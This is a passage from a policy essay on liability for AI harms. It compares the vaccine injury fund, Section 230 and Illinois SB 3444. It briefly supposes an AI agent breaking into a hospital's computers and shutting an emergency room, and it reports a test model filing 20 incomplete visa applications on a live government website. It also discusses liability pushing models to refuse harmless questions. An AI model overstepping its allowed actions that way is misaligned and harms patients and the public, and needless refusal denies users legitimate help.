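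The Act's effect on injuries would be hard to measure. It required manufacturers and doctors to report side effects, so a rise in reports after 1986 could mean more injuries or just more reporting. Petition counts are also unreliable, because the program added flu vaccines in 2005 and shoulder injuries from badly placed injections in 2017. The law also took effect nationwide at once, so there are no states without it to use for comparison.

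Manufacturers replaced DTP with DTaP, which uses purified parts of the pertussis bacterium and causes fewer reactions. HRSA's figures show no DTP doses from 2006 to 2024 and about 130 million DTaP doses. A safer design therefore reached the market under the liability shield, but nobody can say whether the threat of lawsuits would have brought it sooner or driven out the last manufacturer first.

If the FDA already demands more safety than the fear of lawsuits would produce, removing the lawsuits does little to reduce safety. But if Sotomayor was right that the FDA never requires the best feasible design, manufacturers have lost some of their incentive to make vaccines safer. A general-purpose AI model needs no federal license before its release, so replacing lawsuits with an AI compensation fund would remove more of the existing pressure on developers than the vaccine law removed from vaccine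 manufacturers.

### The fight over the table

The health secretary can add injuries to the table or remove them by regulation, which makes the program less predictable than it looks. In January 2021 the outgoing administration issued a rule that would have removed shoulder injuries, but the next administration rescinded it.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before becoming health secretary in 2025, has the same power. A recent petition asks the department to expand the table to more than 300 conditions, according to American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. News reports have speculated that Kennedy may add autism, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) notes. The burden of proof would then shift from claimants to the government, which would have to prove that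 a vaccine did not cause a child's autism. Opponents could challenge such a change in court.

Kennedy has also tried to change which vaccines the government recommends, and a vaccine generally needs a recommendation for routine use in children or pregnant women to enter the program. He dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on these recommendations. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention dropped its universal recommendations for several vaccines, including flu and rotavirus, and in March a federal court blocked key parts of the changes. In October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, Kennedy began a department-wide effort to document health problems reported after vaccination. At that point the table still listed 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine.

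Anyone who wants an AI compensation fund with a table like the Vaccine Injury Table would have to decide who controls the table. If officials can revise it easily, they can keep it current as new models appear, but each new administration can also enlarge or shrink the fund by revising the table.

### Which AI harms would fit a table

A 2017 proposal would copy the vaccine program for self-driving cars. Peter Sie has suggested the same approach for medical AI, and Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics proposed it in 2025 for AI systems that companies test under government supervision.

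Self-driving cars are probably the easiest case. A collision has a time, a place and an identifiable vehicle, and the car's records can show whether the software was driving. An entry in the table might cover any injury from a crash that happened while the software was in control or within a few seconds afterward. Medical AI is harder because the patients are usually already ill. If a program misses a tumor on a scan, someone has to work out how much of the later harm came from the delay rather than from the cancer itself. An entry could still cover a few well-defined errors, such as a dose above a stated limit.

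General-purpose models don't cause a stable set of injuries that could be listed in a table. The flu vaccine causes much the same few side effects every season, and regulators have data from billions of doses. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a single model can write a school essay, give medical advice and break into a hospital's computers. A table written in advance would probably have no entry for the patient who died when a debt collector's AI agent shut down an emergency room. The family would still have to prove causation in the ordinary way, and the program would only spare them from having to prove fault.

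Plaintiffs have already alleged a pattern of suicides after long conversations with a chatbot, which might make these deaths a better candidate for presumed causation. But people also take their own lives without using a chatbot, just as some infants have seizures without a vaccine. If the law presumed causation whenever a death followed heavy use within, say, 30 days, the fund would pay many families whose relatives the chatbot had not harmed. The pertussis cases suggest that a fund can keep operating despite such payments, but that people will read them as proof of harm, whatever its officials say.

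In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) compares vaccine compensation with arrangements for nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage, looking for principles that might suit cross-border AI harms. Tran is more cautious about public money here than in earlier work, and asks what would justify using public resources to underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good.

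The 1986 Act compensates vaccine injuries because a vaccinated child helps to protect other people's children, and the government recommends vaccination partly for that reason. The public therefore owes compensation to a child who suffers a rare injury. This reasoning applies less well to a company that uses an AI agent to collect debts, because the company is mostly serving itself. Supervised testing of AI is closer to vaccination, because the government invites the risk and the public gains from what the regulator learns. A diagnostic program that health officials recommend to every hospital might also be closer.

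A levy on AI companies or their customers would partly answer the objection, since the vaccine fund also gets its money from buyers rather than general taxes. Tran's question would arise again when claims exceeded the money raised by the levy. The vaccine program has spent $5.7 billion in 38 years, and a single $500 billion AI accident would cost almost 90 times as much.

### What a flat levy would do

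For smaller harms, the cost per person could be very low. If an AI fund made 2,000 awards a year of $250,000 each, the awards would cost $500 million, or about 42 cents a year for each of 1.2 billion users, before the cost of running the fund. The number of awards is invented, though it is about twice the number the vaccine program paid in fiscal 2025.

The weakness of a flat levy is that it charges careful and careless developers at the same rate. Suppose two developers have 600 million users each. The careful one's models lead to 200 awards, worth $50 million in total, and the careless one's lead to 1,800, worth $450 million. Each developer pays $250 million, so the careful one covers $200 million of harm that its rival caused.

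If the careless developer could halve its awards by spending $150 million a year on safeguards, the fund would save $225 million, so the safeguards would be worth buying. But the levy would fall equally for both developers, so the careless one would get back only $112.5 million and lose $37.5 million by becoming safer. It would lose more if the fund had more developers, and if the levy were passed on to customers, it might get back nothing.

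The vaccine tax has the same flaw, as HRSA's figures for 2006 to 2024 show.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose | Awards per million doses |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | $0.75 | 3.1 |
| Tdap (tetanus, diphtheria and pertussis booster) | $2.25 | 2.6 |
| HPV | $0.75 | 1.3 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | $2.25 | 1.2 |

A measles, mumps and rubella shot carries three times the tax of a flu shot but leads to fewer than half as many awards. The table shows the number of awards, not their size, but Congress based the tax on neither. Congress could ignore the difference in awards because the FDA licenses every vaccine and inspects how companies make it.

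An AI fund could instead charge each developer according to the awards for injuries its models caused. Someone would then have to establish which model caused each injury. That is easy for a self-driving car, but for an attack that a criminal planned with the help of several chatbots, it would bring back much of the dispute over causation that a no-fault fund is supposed to avoid.

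## 1996: Section 230's immunity for websites and the dispute over shielding AI developers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act limits victims' lawsuits, as the nuclear and vaccine laws do, but unlike them it doesn't set up a way to pay victims. Congress passed it in response to two court decisions about online message boards, which together gave websites a reason not to remove harmful posts.

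In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a distributor, like a newsstand. It was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it neither knew nor had reason to know what the newsletter contained. Four years later a New York court ruled against a rival service, Prodigy, after a user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy removed posts that broke its content rules, and the court held that this editorial control made it a publisher, and so liable for what its users wrote. Services therefore faced less legal risk if they did not moderate at all. Inserra (2026) calls this the "moderator's dilemma" in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230 Protections*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute.

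Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote an amendment to remove the dilemma. Its first protection bars courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider", which usually means a user. The second protects a site that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Neither applies to federal criminal cases or intellectual property claims.

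A person defamed in a post can still sue whoever wrote it. If the writer is anonymous or has no money, the victim gets nothing, because Section 230 creates no fund and does not require websites to carry insurance. A site also does not have to take any safety measures to qualify for the immunity.

### How courts widened the immunity and then narrowed it

The first major case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), began with anonymous ads on AOL for merchandise that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The ads listed Kenneth Zeran as the person to call, though he had nothing to do with them, and he received a flood of angry and threatening calls. AOL removed ads when he complained, but new ones kept appearing, so he sued AOL for doing too little. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the suit, reasoning that a service with millions of users would severely restrict what they could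 post if it might be liable for every message.

Before 1996, a distributor that knew about a harmful item and kept distributing it could be liable. *Zeran* ended that rule for websites, so they are immune even if they ignore a specific complaint. Later decisions extended the immunity to recommendation algorithms and product design, according to *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), which Carson gave to the Senate Commerce Committee as president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

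Courts found some limits to this immunity. Backpage, a classified advertising site, at first escaped liability for ads that promoted sex trafficking. Courts later denied it protection because it had rewritten ads to hide their illegality, which made it a provider of the content. Congress created an exception for sex trafficking in 2018. Inserra argues that the exception mostly silenced lawful discussion of sex, because sites removed anything that looked risky.

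Plaintiffs now try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. The California jury that found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 accepted this approach. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta has since asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not the platform. Section 230 still works as a defense in some cases. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a suit against Google over cryptocurrency scam apps in its store, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint.

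In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms … to Fight Lengthy and Costly Lawsuits* that this makes it harder for services of any size to end a case early. Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, objects in a post collected in Masnick and Beadon's *section 230* that the court turned an immunity from being sued into a mere defense against liability. A company with a good Section 230 defense can still win, but it may have to pay for most of a lawsuit first.

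### Small websites and injured users

That expense is central to the case for Section 230. Inserra puts the cost of a motion to dismiss at $15,000 to $40,000, and occasionally $80,000, while a case that goes further can cost hundreds of thousands. A small site could win every suit and still go out of business. It might also delete any post that drew a complaint, since the post would earn it almost nothing and defending it in court could be ruinous.

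Inserra also cites a 2019 study by Masnick, which found that 28 percent of social media startups succeeded, compared with just under 8 percent of digital music startups. The music startups had much weaker legal protection, but they also had to pay record companies for licenses, so the comparison is weak evidence for Section 230. The argument about legal costs is stronger and does not depend on this comparison.

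Critics reply that the immunity removed the legal incentive to prevent harm. After *Zeran*, a site could ignore a complaint and save the cost of handling it, while the person the post was about bore the loss. Sites still have a commercial reason to moderate, because abuse drives away users, but that reason is weaker when the victim is not a customer. Carson says families whose children were harmed through social media often had no realistic way to hold the companies accountable.

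He also argues that Congress made the immunity almost impossible to correct. In 1996 only 7 percent of Americans had internet access, and Facebook was eight years away. By the time the harms were apparent, the industry was powerful enough to resist changes, and courts had developed little law on what a careful platform should do. Carson calls Section 230 "frozen in place", while Masnick complains that courts have gradually removed much of its usefulness. Congress has rarely amended the law, but judges have narrowed it, so liability is less predictable than it was after *Zeran*.

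### Does Section 230 already cover what an AI model writes?

Courts usually apply a three-part test, under which Section 230 protects a defendant if it runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else created the content. A chatbot company can probably meet the first condition. In a defamation case it can also meet the second. The third is harder to meet, because the user typed only a question and the company's model generated the answer.

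The statute's definition of a content provider further weakens the company's claim to immunity. It includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a developer could lose immunity even if the user was partly responsible. Cox and Wyden both said in 2023 that the law they wrote does not protect the output of tools such as ChatGPT. Carson agrees, because the company selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the terms on which it runs. A site that only hosts something a user made with AI could still have immunity.

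The contrary argument is that a model only rearranges other people's information. On this view, an answer resembles the snippets a search engine displays under its links, because the training text came from third parties and the user's prompt determines the subject. The argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes or closely summarizes a web page, and weak when the model invents an accusation. If Backpage became a content provider by rewriting its customers' ads, a company whose model composes a whole paragraph should be one too.

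Defendants have so far tended to rely on arguments other than Section 230. In 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia over ChatGPT's false claim that a radio host had embezzled money. It won under ordinary defamation law. In *Garcia*, the Florida suicide case, the chatbot company invoked the First Amendment instead of Section 230, and the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that if AI output is not speech, Section 230 has nothing to protect.

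Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin have introduced a bill stating expressly that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. Carson thinks the current text is clear, but he supports the bill because courts read the 1996 text more broadly than many people expected.

Who counts as the author of an AI agent's commands may hardly matter. When the debt collector's agent shuts down the emergency room, the patient's family is suing over a break-in, not over anything the developer published, so the developer's claim to immunity would fail the second part of the test.

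### Should Congress write a new immunity for AI?

Congress could still give AI developers their own immunity. When senators raised Section 230 with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in May 2023, he told them it was not the right framework and that AI needed a new approach. He also assumed that people harmed by AI could already sue under existing law.

Carson opposes a broad immunity for an industry whose future Congress cannot predict. He thinks displacing state laws without a federal replacement would have much the same effect, because plaintiffs would lose their state claims and get nothing in return. He is right about a law that displaces tort claims, but if a law displaced only state rules on testing or disclosure, the patient's family could still sue for negligence.

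The main argument for national protection is that a developer offers the same model in every state. Fifty legislatures could impose conflicting duties, and the strictest might in practice set the rule for the whole country. Carmakers and drug companies already deal with tort laws that vary by state, but they have had decades of cases to learn from. A single federal rule would be easier to follow, and liability under it would be easier to insure.

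A national rule would not have to be lenient, however, since the CLAIM Act's strict liability would also be a national rule. Supporters of immunity therefore need another argument, and the one about small websites does not apply well to large AI developers. A company that can spend $100 million training one model could pay for 1,250 motions to dismiss at $80,000 each. Small firms that build products on other companies' models have a better claim to protection.

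The argument about deleted posts applies better to AI. A developer that could be liable for every bad answer might make its model refuse questions about medicine, chemistry or computer security, including the many harmless and useful ones. Inserra believes generative AI needs a stable liability framework that protects speech. But this argument for protecting answers to questions gives much less support to immunity for a developer whose agent breaks into a hospital's computers.

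Carson would accept preemption as part of a real federal framework. He suggests liability standards that agencies could revise for different categories of risk, mandatory insurance priced based on a system's capability and risk, and safe harbors for developers that pass an outside review. A safe harbor is a liability shield that a company earns by meeting set conditions, so he objects mainly to shields that companies get in exchange for little.

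### Illinois SB 3444

A bill that asked for little had reached the Illinois Senate in February 2026. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), also known as SB 3444, would have given frontier developers immunity for "critical harms". These are disasters in which a model causes or materially enables 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also has to come about in one of two ways:

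- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing. To qualify for protection from liability, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its test results at release. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a developer that was only negligent would not be liable.

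The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. The protocol also had to state "whether and how" outsiders would assess the risks, so a developer could say that they would not. The condition that the developer follow the protocol did not expressly apply after the release date. A developer needed no new documents for a new model if it reasonably foresaw no material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated.

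A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. Several developers had already signed testing agreements with the federal government, so the second option might have required little more of them.

The bill offered victims no fund, insurance or fixed payment. It would have made the clearest difference in a case where an uninsured developer worth $50 billion carelessly lets a model attack computer systems on its own, destroying property but injuring nobody. The table covers this case on the assumption that the victims can prove negligence and nobody else is liable.

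| Property damage | Most victims could collect under negligence law | Under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $50 billion | $0 |

Under SB 3444, a developer would be better off causing $1.1 billion of damage than $900 million. The Price-Anderson Act also limits what the nuclear industry pays for the worst accidents, but only above about $16 billion. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses nearly the same thresholds as SB 3444 for the opposite purpose, to make developers strictly liable.

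The family of one patient who died in one emergency room could still have sued the developer, because the harm was too small for the immunity to apply. If the same agent had shut down hundreds of hospitals and 100 patients had died, every family would have lost its negligence claim against the developer. The families could still have sued the debt collector, but it could not have paid them all.

### Who supported the bill, and what became of it

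OpenAI testified for SB 3444, saying the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, but under SB 3444 victims would have had to prove intent or recklessness. She expects that to be very hard in cases involving AI.

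In May OpenAI changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in its testimony to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards common national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the immunity for an endorsement. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* notes that the bill's sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

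Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. Under SB 3444, developers had to publish protocols and reports only if they wanted the immunity, so without the immunity the bill would have had almost no effect.

The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 with no committee vote on record (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of the largest developers. Governor JB Pritzker had signed it by July 6 (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Only the state attorney general can enforce it (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*), so it gives injured people no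 new right to sue.

### What Washington has offered developers

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. One proposal would stop states from penalizing developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. The effect would depend on what counts as a penalty. Victims could still sue if the word covers only fines, but if it includes damages, OpenAI might escape the suit over the Florida State University shooting. An AI agent that broke the law on its own would be a harder case, because there might be no guilty third party.

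The framework also called for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies could apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. A bill by Senator Ted Cruz would allow waivers of up to ten years, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026). An exempt company could still be sued, but the plaintiff could not cite a breach of the waived regulation as evidence of carelessness.

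In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Carson's organization asked the Senate to set minimum standards and let states go further. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, were arguing that existing liability law would work better than new rules, Eastland reported. On September 21 Bessent accused the AI labs of warning about a 10 percent chance of extinction while asking the government to "take the liability off of our hands". "We will not do that," he told CNBC, according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers … must take the fall*.

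It is unclear which request he meant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay that month urging labs to slow down and asking for the government's help in making safety standards binding. FedScoop reported on September 15 that Amodei used the essay to seek a narrow waiver so that companies could talk to one another about safety. Such a waiver would protect those conversations but would not excuse a developer from paying for harm that its model caused.

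The administration has since considered leniency of its own. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. The order followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the episode. On November 12 task force officials reportedly advised federal agencies to limit penalties for cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months, because companies that feared punishment might withhold important information. This account of the closed meeting comes from one anonymous official cited in a Chinese news report, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026).

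Such advice would affect only what regulators do. An agency can decide not to fine a developer that reports a hospital break-in, but it cannot dismiss the family's lawsuit, and the report might give the family's lawyers the evidence they need. Developers could therefore still have a reason not to report. Congress could remove that reason by barring plaintiffs from using the reports in court, but that would make negligence even harder to prove.
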